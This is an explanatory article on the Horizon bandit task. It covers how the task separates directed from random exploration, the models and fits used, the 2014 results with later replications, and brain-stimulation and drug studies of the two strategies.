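# The Horizon Task: Measuring Directed and Random Exploration in People and in AI Models

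## Why exploration is hard to measure

The Horizon task is a psychology experiment that measures how far people explore, meaning that they give up reward now to learn something that may earn them more later. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* as a game with two virtual slot machines, in which the player sometimes has one choice to make and sometimes six. Comparing behaviour in the two cases gives a score for directed exploration, which is choosing an option because the player can learn more from it, and a score for random exploration, which is choosing more variably when there is time to use what one learns, so that chance leads the player to other options. Psychologists have since used the task to compare individuals, and AI researchers have given it to language models. Interpreting the scores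 in either case requires understanding a problem with earlier, simpler experiments.

*Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (Geana, 2015), a Princeton dissertation, illustrates the choice between exploiting and exploring with a drive home in heavy traffic after a football game. The highway will get the driver home in about an hour, while a side road might be faster or might get the driver lost. Staying on the highway is exploitation, which means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence. Taking the side road is exploration. The value of exploring depends partly on how often the driver will make the trip again. If the driver makes it every week, a good shortcut saves time on every later trip, while a bad one wastes a single evening. A driver who is about to move away could benefit from the shortcut only tonight.

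### Bandits, horizon and regret

Researchers study this choice with bandit tasks, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The player chooses between two or more options, called arms. Each arm gives points that vary around an average the player does not know, and the player learns about an arm only by choosing it. In the simplest version, the averages stay fixed throughout the game. The horizon is the number of free choices the player gets in a game.

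Regret is the expected reward of the best arm minus that of the arm the player chose. If one arm averages 60 points and the other 50, every choice of the second adds 10 points of regret, even when it happens to yield 65. A player who keeps testing both arms accumulates regret by exploring. A greedy agent, which always chooses the arm with the higher observed average, can accumulate more. If the better arm gives low rewards at first, the greedy agent may abandon it and add 10 points of regret with every remaining choice.

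A longer horizon makes information more valuable because the player has more chances to use it. Suppose one arm always gives 60 points and the player knows this. The other arm also gives a constant amount, but the player knows only that it is equally likely to be 40 or 70. Its expected value is 55, so a player with one choice should take the known arm. A player with six choices should try the unknown arm first, which earns 55 points on average. The player then knows which arm is better and can choose it five times, earning 70 points each time if it is the new arm and 60 if it is the known one, or 65 on average. The expected total is 380 points, compared with 360 for always choosing the known arm. Over a horizon of h choices, trying the unknown arm first changes the expected total by 5(h − 2) points, which is a loss of 5 at a horizon of one, no change at two, and a gain of 20 at six.

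The unknown arm is equally good in all these cases, which differ only in how many later choices can benefit from testing it. A greedy choice can therefore be correct for immediate reward but incorrect for total reward. *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice* used this distinction when it asked a hundred players of the Horizon task how confident they were in their choices, both for immediate reward and for total reward.

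The calculation was easy because one look at the unknown arm was enough to show whether it was better. When payoffs vary, a single observation reveals little, and the player has to consider every sequence of choices and outcomes that might follow. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins and colleagues found an exact solution for one idealised case, in which the arms do not change, the game never ends and rewards count for less the further off they are. Their method gives each arm an index, and the best policy is always to choose the arm with the highest one. Such solutions are hard to apply to ordinary life, where there are many options and the horizon is uncertain. Averaging over all possible futures is "surely beyond what any brain can perform", according to *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism*, so people must be using some kind of shortcut.

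### Two ways of exploring

One shortcut is to add a bonus to the arm the player knows less about. With two arms, the player treats the less-sampled one as if it were worth

R + α

where R is the arm's average payoff so far and α is the information bonus, in points. This is directed exploration in its plainest form. It leaves open how large the bonus should be, and upper-confidence-bound rules supply an answer. Lai and Robbins proposed rules of this family in 1985, and Auer and colleagues published simpler and faster versions in 2002. In one simple form, the player chooses the arm with the largest value of

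R + c · s/√n

where n is the number of times the player has chosen that arm, s is the typical scatter of a single payoff, and c sets how much weight uncertainty gets. The term s/√n is the usual standard error of an average, and it halves each time the number of observations quadruples. The player in effect judges each arm by how good it could plausibly turn out to be.

Random exploration does not require the player to keep track of uncertainty at all. The player adds noise to the value of each arm and takes the higher total, so the arm that looks worse sometimes wins. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing arm B over arm A is

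P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp[(R_A − R_B)/σ])

where σ is the decision noise, in points. (Many papers write β for 1/σ.) With σ close to zero the player behaves like a greedy agent, and with a very large σ like someone tossing a coin. Softmax is gentler than the older epsilon-greedy rule, under which the player exploits most of the time and otherwise picks an arm entirely at random, however bad it looks.

Noise takes little computation, and well-tuned noise can come close to optimal performance, as *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes. But noise isn't directed toward informative options. Softmax picks a familiar mediocre arm as often as an unfamiliar arm with the same average, although the player learns much only from the unfamiliar one. Noise also lowers the player's expected score at each choice, and the player can make up the loss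 only through later choices. With one choice left, departing from the better-looking arm loses points on average.

Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, is random but takes account of uncertainty. For each arm the player draws a number

x ~ Normal(R, s²/n)

and chooses the arm with the largest x. Put less formally, the player imagines one average for each arm that would fit the evidence, and then acts as though the imagined averages were true. When the player knows little, the draws range widely and choices vary a good deal. As observations accumulate the draws tighten around the observed averages and the choices settle down. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* classes this as a more refined kind of random exploration. The classification is reasonable, but it means that "random" cannot be shorthand for "indifferent to uncertainty".

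### The confound between reward and information

Directed exploration is hard to tell apart from softmax noise in an ordinary bandit task because the player decides how often to sample each arm. In theory the two differ because an information bonus depends on how often the player has sampled each arm, unlike softmax noise. But people mostly choose the arm that has paid better, so they learn more about it, and the less-known arm is usually also the one that has looked worse. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, describe this as a correlation between an arm's estimated value and the uncertainty about it, which develops over the trials as players favour the higher-value arm. Players also seldom go back to an arm that paid poorly the first time, so an average that is too low through bad luck tends to stay too low.

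The following ten-trial game is invented, with payoffs that scatter by about 8 points around each arm's average.

| Trial | Arm chosen | Payoff | Average of A so far | Average of B so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 62 | 62.0 | – |
| 2 | B | 54 | 62.0 | 54.0 |
| 3 | A | 57 | 59.5 | 54.0 |
| 4 | A | 66 | 61.7 | 54.0 |
| 5 | A | 59 | 61.0 | 54.0 |
| 6 | A | 61 | 61.0 | 54.0 |
| 7 | B | 57 | 61.0 | 55.5 |
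| 8 | A | 63 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| 9 | A | 55 | 60.4 | 55.5 |
| 10 | A | 60 | 60.4 | 55.5 |

On trial 7, the player chose arm B, even though arm A had averaged 61 points over five plays and arm B had given 54 points on its only play.

The player may have deliberately chosen B to gain information for the three remaining choices. B is preferred if its information bonus exceeds A's by more than 7 points. For example, the upper-confidence-bound rule with c set to 2 gives B a value of 70.0 (54 plus a bonus of 16) and A a value of 68.2 (61 plus 7.2).

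The choice of B could just as well be noise. A softmax player with decision noise of 5 points would choose B in this position 20% of the time, without taking into account how little is known about B. A player using Thompson sampling would choose it 21% of the time. An observer could not tell these two players apart from one such choice, or even from a few dozen.

The player may also have made a mistake. Suppose the player misremembered the 66 points of trial 4 as coming from B. The player would then think B averaged 60 and A averaged 59.75, so the greedy choice would be B. An analyst using the true payoffs would record that choice as a departure from the better arm, even though the player wasn't exploring. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* warns that with a standard noise parameter, "poor learning looks like exploration".

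The confound can also hide real information seeking. On trials 3 to 6 the player chose A every time, as a greedy agent would. But a player with an information bonus of 5 points would have made the same four choices, because B was more than 5 points behind A throughout. This is why Geana describes directed exploration in sequential tasks as hard both to observe and to confirm.

Fitting a statistical model to hundreds of choices helps only partly. Separating a bonus from a difference in value requires choices in which the less-known arm looked at least as good as the other. These are scarce because people tend to choose the arm that looks better, so the arm they know less about is usually the one that looks worse. The analyst must also assume how players learn, such as how quickly they forget or how much weight they give to the latest payoff. If the assumption is wrong, the model's values for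 the arms will be wrong too, and the error can distort the estimate of the bonus or of the noise.

Studies before 2014 disagreed on whether people seek information at all. Geana lists four, published between 1995 and 2009, that found evidence that they do. But Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, found a negligible uncertainty bonus in the choices of 14 people playing a bandit task with drifting payoffs. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, found that a penalty for uncertainty described the choices of 62 people better than a bonus did.

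The confound is a plausible reason why some experiments failed to find directed exploration, as Cogliati Dezza, Yu and colleagues suggest in *Learning the value of information and reward over time* (2017). It is probably not the only reason, because the experiments also differed in what players stood to lose and in whether the payoffs changed during play. In *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* (2012), Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts argued that people are curious about the unknown and cautious towards it at the same time, and that caution has more influence when exploring can cost real money. If they are right, some of the disagreement between experiments reflects how people behave under different stakes, and a cleaner measurement would not remove it.

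The Horizon task measures exploration more cleanly by telling players which arm to choose on the first few trials of each game, so that how much they know about an arm no longer depends on how much reward it has given. Players then have either one free choice or six. Someone who is error-prone or likes unfamiliar things should be equally so in both cases, so a difference in behavior between the two is better evidence of exploration.

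## The 2014 experiment

For *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, Wilson and colleagues recruited 31 Princeton students aged 18 to 24, who took part for course credit. Each student played 320 short games in four blocks of 80. Half the games had one free choice and half had six. The two lengths were mixed, so players had to keep adjusting to the horizon.

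### One game

At the start of a game the player sees two slot machines, drawn as columns of empty boxes. Columns of five boxes mean a game of five trials and columns of ten boxes a game of ten, so the player knows from the outset how long the game will last. On each trial the player plays one machine. The payoff appears in that machine's next box and an "XX" fills the matching box of the other machine. Both records stay on the screen until the game ends. (When researchers later gave the task to language models, they had to write this record out as text.)

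Payoffs are whole numbers between 1 and 100. They follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two in three fall within 8 points of the machine's average. One machine averages 40 or 60 points, and the other averages 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points more or less. The averages stay the same throughout a game. Each game has a new pair of machines, so what a player learns about a machine is useful only in that game.

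On the first four trials, a green square marks the box the player must open. In the unequal information condition ([1 3]), the player plays one machine once and the other three times during these forced-choice trials. In the equal information condition ([2 2]), the player plays each machine twice. From the fifth trial on, the player chooses freely.

An unequal game might go as follows, with invented payoffs.

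| Trial | Who picks the machine | Left machine | Right machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experimenter | XX | 63 |
| 2 | Experimenter | XX | 55 |
| 3 | Experimenter | 52 | XX |
| 4 | Experimenter | XX | 62 |
| 5 | Player | ? | ? |

The right machine has averaged 60 points, and the left machine gave 52 on its only play. If the columns have five boxes, trial 5 is the last one and the player should choose the right machine. If they have ten, five more choices follow, and trying the left machine again might be worth the risk of a lower score on this trial, since the 52 may have been bad luck.

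Such bad luck is common when the machines are close. With a true gap of 4 points, the worse machine has the higher observed average after the forced trials in about a third of unequal games. With a gap of 30 points, this happens in fewer than one game in a thousand. Averaged across the five gaps, it happens in about 13% of unequal games and 11% of equal ones. More evidence can therefore help, but in most games the machine with the higher observed average is the better one.

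Wilson and colleagues told players to earn as many points as they could. Their illustrated instructions also explained that each machine's average stays constant within a game, that the scatter of payoffs stays the same throughout the experiment, and that one machine is always better on average. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* (Krueger, Wilson and Cohen, 2017) used a later version in which players gained points in one half and lost them in the other. Its *Supplementary Material* includes the full instructions, with an example of a machine that has an average of 50 and pays 52 points, then 56, then 45. Krueger and colleagues did not tell players that one machine always averages 40 or 60, or what the possible gaps are, so players had to learn the usual range of payoffs as they played.

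Participants in the 2014 experiment received course credit, so exploring could lose them points but not money. Later versions paid for performance. In *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, for example, the researchers told participants that they would convert points into real money. This difference could matter if, as Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts argued, people become more cautious about the unknown when money is at stake. But Krueger and colleagues paid a small performance bonus of up to $3 and still found both kinds of exploration, so the effects do not depend on the points having no monetary value.

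### Why only the first free choice counts

Each student in the 2014 experiment made 1,120 free choices, but the main analysis uses only the first free choice from each of the 320 games. By that point in both short and long games, the student has seen four payoffs, under the same two information conditions, but the number of choices left differs. Later free choices in long games can't be compared in this way because short games have only one free choice.

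In the later choices, reward and information are also confounded again. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, measured this over the course of the game by correlating which machine had the higher average with which one the player had seen more often. The correlation was about zero at the first free choice because the experimenters had decided the earlier plays. It became positive soon afterwards, once players were choosing for themselves.

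The horizon also shrinks during a long game. At the sixth free choice, players have no later choice in which to use new information, just as in a short game. Wilson and colleagues found that decision noise fell during long games, as expected if players explored and then stopped. Zajkowski and colleagues found that players chose both the less-known machine and the worse machine less often as the game went on, but could not tell how much of the decline was in directed exploration and how much was in random exploration. Using only the first free choice in each game avoids this problem, but discards about 70% of the free choices.

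### From choices to two scores

Wilson and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the first free choices. The probability of choosing a given arm is

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ΔR + αΔI + B)/σ])

where ΔR is that arm's observed average minus the other arm's. ΔI is +1 if the arm is the less-sampled one, −1 if it is the more-sampled one, and 0 when the player has seen both arms equally often. The information bonus α, the side preference B and the decision noise σ are all in points. B is positive if the arm stands on the side of the screen that the player tends to favour and negative if it stands on the other. Without αΔI and B, the formula is the softmax rule.

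Plotting p against ΔR gives a choice curve. With no side preference, the curve for the less-known arm crosses 50% at ΔR = −α, the indifference point. For example, a player with a bonus of 8 chooses the less-known arm half the time when it is 8 points behind. More noise (a larger σ) makes the curve flatter. Near the indifference point, one more point of reward raises the probability of choosing an arm by about 6 percentage points if σ is 4, and by about 3 if σ is 8.

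The illustrative percentages below are the probability that a player chooses the less-known arm. The player has no bonus and a noise of 4 at horizon 1, and a bonus of 8 and a noise of 8 at horizon 6. Each middle column changes only the bonus or only the noise.

| ΔR (less-known arm minus the other) | Horizon 1: α = 0, σ = 4 | Bonus only: α = 8, σ = 4 | Noise only: α = 0, σ = 8 | Horizon 6: α = 8, σ = 8 |
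|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1% | 5% | 8% | 18% |
| −8 | 12% | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 73% |
| +8 | 88% | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| +20 | 99% | 100% | 92% | 97% |

In the invented game above, ΔR was −8. This player would take the left machine 12% of the time in a short game, since 1/(1 + exp(8/4)) is 0.12. In a long game, the bonus exactly cancels the 8-point deficit, so the player takes the left machine half the time. At ΔR = +8, the player chooses the less-known machine 88% of the time at both horizons, because the effects of the larger bonus and the larger noise in the long game cancel. An analyst who looked only at games with ΔR = +8 would conclude that the horizon made no difference. Separating a shift of the curve from a flattening requires games with many different values of ΔR.

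Wilson and colleagues fitted the model separately for each person, horizon and information condition. This gave ten numbers per person: two bonuses (the equal condition has none), four noise values and four side preferences. The directed exploration score is the bonus at horizon 6 minus the bonus at horizon 1, and the random exploration score is the noise at horizon 6 minus the noise at horizon 1.

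Later researchers often report simpler measures alongside the fitted ones. For directed exploration, they use the share of unequal games in which a person chooses the less-known arm, written p(high info). For random exploration, they use the share of equal games in which the person chooses the arm with the lower average, written p(low mean). Each score is the increase in that share from horizon 1 to horizon 6. These shares can be calculated without fitting a model, but Zajkowski and colleagues point out that they separate the two kinds of exploration less cleanly. For example, if the five values of ΔR in the table were equally common, the player with a bonus of 8 would choose the less-known arm 68% of the time with a noise of 4, and 65% with a noise of 8. The extra noise would lower the measure of information seeking even though the bonus stayed the same.

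The fitted scores also depend on the assumption that players judge each machine by the plain average of its payoffs. This is a fair approximation when the payoffs stay on the screen. Zajkowski and colleagues used a version of the task that did not keep the payoffs from the forced choices in view, so they added a learning process to the model. Their participants gave too much weight to the most recent payoffs and to their prior expectations. Under the simpler model, some of these memory errors would have counted as decision noise.

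### What the students did

Wilson and colleagues based their results on 30 students. In the long games, the students chose the less-known machine half the time when its observed average was about 8 points lower. The information bonus was larger at horizon 6 than at horizon 1 in 25 of the 30 students, and the average increase was about five times its standard error (t(29) = 5.05, p < 0.0001).

The choice curves were also flatter in the long games. Decision noise rose with the horizon (F(1,119) = 65.97, p < 10⁻⁸), increasing in 28 of the 30 students. If the horizon had no effect, about 15 students would show an increase on each measure by chance.

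Noise also differed slightly between equal and unequal games (F(1,119) = 5.06, p < 0.05), but the longer horizon raised it by similar amounts in both (p = 0.96 for the interaction). Krueger and colleagues later found more noise in unequal games. Thompson sampling would also produce more noise in those games, because three forced trials on one machine and one on the other leave the comparison less certain than two on each. In its plain form, it would not produce the horizon effect. The forced trials leave a player equally uncertain in short and long games, so a player whose variability depended only on uncertainty would be equally variable in both.

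The 2014 experiment had a small sample of 30 students from one university, but later studies found the same effects. Krueger and colleagues recruited 39 people and excluded five who performed no better than chance. The remaining 34 showed both effects, whether they were trying to gain points or avoid losing them. In the largest test, *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 1,392 participants, apparently including those from 2014. The information bonus rose with the horizon (t(1389) = 15.74), and so did the noise in equal games (t(1389) = 14.97) and unequal games (t(1267) = 12.25). The paper mainly addresses the separate question of whether that noise is truly random.

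The t values in the pooled data are large partly because the data include many people. Dividing t by the square root of the sample size gives the average change divided by its standard deviation across people. For the information bonus, this is 0.92 in the 2014 experiment and 0.42 in the pooled data. If the changes follow a bell curve, 0.92 means that about 82% of people show an increase, close to the 25 out of 30 in 2014, and 0.42 means that about 66% do.

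In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) found an even weaker effect among 82 students in Arizona. The share of choices going to the less-known machine rose from 51.5% to 54.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Only 47 of the 82 students showed any increase, compared with about 41 expected by chance. The effect on random exploration was clearer. The share of choices going to the worse machine rose from 28.8% to 35.5% (p < 0.001), and 57 students showed an increase.

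Some of the drop since 2014 may come from shorter testing, which makes each person's score less precise. The 2014 students completed 2,400 trials each, including forced trials. The pooled data of Luo and colleagues contain about 913 trials per person, and the psychotic illness study used 120 games, compared with 320 in the original. The horizon effect is well established for groups, but a single person's failure to show it is much weaker evidence because it may reflect measurement error as easily as a lack of exploration.

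### What the short games are for

Some people like the unfamiliar and others avoid it, whether or not they can use what they learn. Krueger and colleagues call a preference for the uncertain option for its own sake "uncertainty seeking". They distinguish it from "information seeking", which aims at better choices later. In a bandit task with only one horizon, the two look the same because the less-known option is both more uncertain and more informative.

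The short games separate them. Information from the only free choice has no later use, so a player who still favours the less-known arm must have another reason. If that reason has the same strength in long games, then

α₁ = taste
α₆ = taste + exploration

and subtracting α₁ from α₆ leaves exploration. Imagine one person whose bonus goes from −4 in short games to 4 in long ones, and another whose bonus goes from 6 to 8. In long games the second person chooses the less-known arm more often and would seem the keener explorer. But that person's bonus has risen by only 2 points, against 8 for the first, who normally avoids the unknown and overcomes this when there is something to gain.

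The same subtraction applies to noise. Some people are careless or find the averages hard to judge, so their choices vary even when they have only one choice to make. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the horizon 1 baseline controls for differences in this variability as well as for attitudes to ambiguity.

Krueger and colleagues compared gains with losses, which was a useful test of the method. Players favoured the less-known machine more when they were losing points, both in the long games and in the short games, where exploring is useless. The increase from horizon 1 to horizon 6 was much the same for losses as for gains. The subtraction therefore removed a change in preference that had nothing to do with the horizon, but which could be mistaken for extra exploration in the long games alone.

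That preference may come from prior expectations rather than taste. Krueger and colleagues found that prior expectations explained their data better than prospect theory, on which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Suppose a player expects a machine to average 40 points and gives this expectation as much weight as one payoff. The player's estimate is 50 after a single payoff of 60 and 55 after three payoffs averaging 60, so the less-known machine seems 5 points worse although its record is just as good. A player who expects to lose 40 points and sees losses averaging 60 on both machines will think the less-known machine 5 points better. The subtraction removes this bias too, as long as the player's expectations are the same at both horizons.

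A difference between two conditions can still mislead when people differ mainly in the baseline. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues asked their 82 students to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. Students who placed less value on delayed money had lower directed exploration scores, as one would expect if exploring is an investment in the future. But the link came mainly from the short games, where what students learned from the uncertain machine could not help them later. The impatient students picked that machine more often in these games, which lowered their scores because the researchers subtracted the short-game rate from the long-game rate.

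Witte and colleagues also question what the rise in the bonus means. In their data, people avoided the less-known option in short games and were close to neutral about it in long ones. They concluded that a longer horizon makes people avoid uncertainty less but does not make them seek information. Their version had 80 games and no on-screen record of payoffs, so participants had to remember more than in the original. The 2014 students, however, did favour the less-known option in long games, where their indifference point was near −8. People responded to the horizon in both studies, but a positive score alone does not show that someone prefers the less-known option.

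The subtraction is less reliable for noise because it removes the effect of ordinary carelessness only if a player is equally careless in both kinds of game. A player can correct a mistake on the first of six choices on the next trial, so they might reasonably take less care over it than over the only choice in a short game. This would raise σ at horizon 6 even if the player were not trying to learn more, and fitting the model would not separate it from random exploration.

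### How an ideal player would choose

Wilson and colleagues compared the students with an ideal player, one who earns the most points possible on average. The *Supplementary Material* by Krueger and colleagues describes the method, which they adapted from the 2014 paper. The ideal player knows how much payoffs vary but starts with a flat prior, meaning that it treats every possible average as equally likely before the first payoff. For each machine, it needs to remember only the number of payoffs it has seen and their total.

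The calculation runs backwards from the end of the game. At the last choice, each machine is worth its observed average. At the choice before that, a machine is worth its expected payoff plus the value of the best final choice, averaged over the possible payoffs. Repeating this step leads back to the first free choice. To keep this manageable, Krueger and colleagues allowed only 21 possible payoffs per trial in long games. That still left 42⁵ (about 131 million) ways for the five choices before the last one to play out, although many of these leave the player with the same counts and totals.

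A simpler calculation gives a good idea of how large the bonus should be. Suppose the player looks only one step ahead, makes one choice, and then spends the other five on whichever machine looks better. What matters is how far one more payoff is likely to move a machine's observed average. If the player has seen the machine n times, the next payoff has a standard deviation of 8√(1 + 1/n) around the current average, which combines the scatter of a single payoff with doubt about the true average. That payoff then makes up one part in n + 1 of the new average. The new average therefore differs from the old one by a standard deviation of

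s = 8√(1 + 1/n) / (n + 1) = 8/√(n(n + 1))

The value of s is 8/√2, or 5.7 points, for a machine seen once and 8/√12, or 2.3 points, for a machine seen three times, so one more look at the less-known machine is much more likely to change the player's mind.

Now let the less-known machine be D points behind. Trying it costs D points at once. In return, its new average may come out ahead of its rival's, and the player can then switch to it. Averaged over all possible payoffs, including the many that change nothing, the gain on each later choice is

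G(D, s) = s · [φ(D/s) − (D/s) · (1 − Φ(D/s))]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a given point. Playing the better-known machine brings information as well, since its average may fall below the other's, and the same formula gives the value of that. With five choices left after the current one, the player is indifferent when

D = 5 · [G(D, 5.7) − G(D, 2.3)]

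The indifference point is a gap of about 3.9 points. At that gap, playing the less-known machine once has a 25% chance of changing which machine looks better, and it adds an average of 0.82 points to each later choice. Playing the better-known machine again has a 5% chance of changing which looks better and adds an average of 0.04 points. Over five later choices, the difference of 0.78 points equals the 3.9 points given up on the current choice. The indifference point would be 1.3 points with only one later choice and zero with none.

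This approximation ignores anything the player learns after the first free choice, so the exact bonus will be somewhat different. To find it, Wilson and colleagues simulated the ideal player's choices and fitted their logistic model to them. Both the ideal bonus and the students' bonus rose with the horizon, but the students' was larger. By the one-step calculation, trying the less-known machine when it is 8 points behind loses 8 points and gains back about 1 over the next five choices. The average student was indifferent between the machines at this point, even though exploring meant a net loss of about 7 points.

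The students' noise departs further from the ideal, which is zero. As Sadeghiyeh and colleagues note, an optimal player always takes the option with the highest expected total, so its choices are random only when two options tie. In equal games, reward and information do not conflict, because the player has seen each machine twice and one more payoff typically moves either average by the same amount, 8/√6, or about 3.3 points. On the one-step calculation, the machine that looks worse offers no more useful information than the one that looks better, and it has a lower expected payoff. The rise in noise in these games is good evidence that the horizon changes how people choose, but it does not help them as a well-judged bonus would.

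Wilson and colleagues suggested that random exploration makes up for the difficulty of working out the right bonus. If the bonus is wrong, some variability may limit the damage. This is plausible for problems too hard to solve exactly, and people may carry the habit into a game where it lowers their score. The experiment did not test this explanation. Krueger and colleagues found that their participants at first picked the better machine much less often than was optimal, but came closer to the optimal rate as each long game went on.

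Even directed exploration may add very little reward in this task. Witte and colleagues simulated players with different parameters and found that the strength of directed exploration did not affect total reward, either with their own payoffs or with those Zajkowski and colleagues had used. With the Zajkowski payoffs, choosing the less-known machine first in a long unequal game changed which machine looked better in 12.5% of games, for the better in 9.3% and for the worse in 3.2%. With Witte and colleagues' own payoffs, it never did. Exploring more in longer games was sensible, but participants had usually learned most of what they needed to know from the four forced trials.

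## Brain stimulation and other tests that the two strategies are separate

The Horizon task gives each person one score for directed exploration and one for random exploration, but both could reflect a single tendency to explore. People who score high on one tend to score a little higher on the other. Zajkowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 among 277 players, and Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, found correlations of about 0.18 among 416. These weak correlations could come from two processes that both increase when someone is keen to explore, as Zajkowski and colleagues suggest, or from one process that each score measures imprecisely.

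An experiment that changes one score but not the other is stronger evidence that the two strategies are separate than a comparison between different people. If a single tendency produced both scores, anything that weakened it should lower both. An experiment can also test the same people with and without the intervention, whereas high and low scorers may differ in intelligence, motivation and much else.

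### Stimulating the frontopolar cortex

The frontopolar cortex is at the very front of the brain, behind the forehead. Imaging studies had already linked it to exploration, but some defined exploration as choosing the more informative option, and others, including the 2006 study by Daw and colleagues, defined it as choosing the option with the lower value. In an ordinary bandit task these are often the same choices, so the studies could not show which strategy the region supports.

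Zajkowski and colleagues disturbed the right frontopolar cortex with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which magnetic pulses from a coil against the head induce electric currents in the brain tissue beneath. They gave 600 pulses in 40 seconds, a pattern that can make the tissue less excitable for up to 50 minutes. Participants then played 160 games, which took about 43 minutes on average. As a control, the same people received the same stimulation at the vertex, the top of the head, in another session at least five days earlier or later. The researchers varied the order of the two sessions between participants, so practice should not have favoured either site.

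Thirty-one adults aged 19 to 32 took part. Five performed at chance in both sessions and one did not return for the second, which left 25 people with complete data.

After vertex stimulation, participants chose the less-known machine more often in long games than in short ones, as usual. Frontopolar stimulation reduced this difference, which measures directed exploration (F(1,24) = 4.96, p = 0.036). It reduced choices of the less-known machine in long games (t(24) = 2.62, p = 0.008 on a one-sided test) but not in short ones (t(24) = −0.30). The paper gives no standardised effect size, but the F value implies that the average fall in directed exploration was about 0.45 times the standard deviation of the change across people. Random exploration, measured by choices of the worse machine in equal games, did not change significantly (F(1,24) = 1.24, p = 0.28).

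This pattern makes some simpler explanations unlikely. If the stimulation had tired or distracted people, they would probably have chosen more erratically in both short and long games. If it had made them ignore the length of the game, the horizon effect would have shrunk for both directed and random exploration.

In the fitted model, the information bonus in long games also fell, by about 4.8 points, with a 99% probability that the true change was a decrease. Decision noise showed no clear change. But the model also estimates players' prior expectations, and a lower expectation can look like a smaller bonus. Subtracting the short-game bonus avoids this problem, because the model assumes the same expectation in short and long games. The resulting directed exploration score fell by about 3.1 points, with a 94% probability of a decrease, which is reasonable but weaker evidence.

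Zajkowski and colleagues also enlarged their sample from 16 to 31 after feedback from the paper's reviewers. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but adding participants after seeing a first set of results makes a chance finding more likely to pass the 0.05 threshold, and the p-value of 0.036 is not far below it.

The location of the effect is also uncertain, because the magnetic field reaches neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex and stimulation can change activity in regions connected to the target. This uncertainty matters more for claims about the frontopolar cortex than for the claim that the two strategies are separate, which requires only that some part of the brain contributes more to one strategy than to the other.

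Later work on the region is mixed, and none of it repeats the experiment. Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko (2025), in *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex*, applied a weak electric current meant to inhibit the same region in 42 people. Participants learned which buttons went with which numbers, and the correct combination changed without notice every 33 to 48 trials. The current did not change the number of exploratory trials (F(1,40) = 0.15, p = 0.70). It also had no detectable effect on blood oxygen near the target, so it may have been too weak. In addition, the task did not separate directed from random exploration.

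Ainsworth, Galeazzi and colleagues (2025) found in *Transient frontopolar cortex stimulation induces prolonged disruption to counterfactual processing* that brief electrical stimulation of the frontopolar cortex in two macaques reduced exploration of an alternative rule in a card-sorting task. *Meta-Analysis Reveals That Explore-Exploit Decisions are Dissociable by Activation* combined human imaging studies and found more activity during exploration than exploitation in several areas, including the insula and the cingulate cortex, but not in the frontal pole. The meta-analysis did not separate directed from random exploration, so it could have missed a region that supports only directed exploration.

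### A drug that changed the other score

Even if brain stimulation changed only directed exploration, both strategies might still depend on a single system. Directed exploration requires the player to keep track of what is unknown and to plan ahead, so it may be easier to disrupt, and a mild disturbance to that system could lower the directed score first. An intervention that changed random but not directed exploration would count against this explanation.

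*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* looked for such a pattern with a drug that raises levels of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that makes neurons more responsive. According to one theory, a high background level of noradrenaline makes decisions noisier and so encourages random exploration. In two double-blind sessions a week apart, 22 students took 40 mg of atomoxetine in one and a placebo in the other. About three hours after each dose, they played 120 games with horizons of 1, 6 and 11. The researchers expected the drug to increase decision noise in the longer games but not to affect the information bonus.

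The drug had no detectable effect on the bonus (F(1,126) = 0.28, p = 0.60) or on how much it grew with the horizon (p = 0.78). It did change how much noise grew with the horizon (F(2,252) = 4.73, p < 0.01), but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The table gives the increase in noise, in points, calculated from the group estimates in the paper.

| Games | Increase in noise | Placebo | Atomoxetine |
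|---|---|---|---|
| Equal information | Horizon 1 to 6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Equal information | Horizon 1 to 11 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Unequal information | Horizon 1 to 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Unequal information | Horizon 1 to 11 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

Most studies measure random exploration with the comparison in the first row, where the increase in noise was slightly larger with the drug. The drug reduced the increase in the unequal games and at horizon 11. Part of this reduction came from the short games, where noise tended to be higher with the drug (p = 0.07). In unequal games, for example, the drug cut the increase from horizon 1 to horizon 6 by 3.2 points, of which 1.0 came from more noise at horizon 1 and 2.2 from less noise at horizon 6.

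The researchers suggest that noradrenaline might reduce noise rather than add to it. They also suggest that the drug may have counteracted tiredness late in a long session, or strengthened short bursts of noradrenaline instead of raising the background level. Any of these could be right, but the failed prediction weakens the case for two systems, because either an increase or a decrease in noise would have counted as a selective effect. An earlier study of reboxetine, which acts similarly, found no effect on exploration, but it was less likely to detect one because it gave the drug and the placebo to different people and used a task that confounds reward with information.

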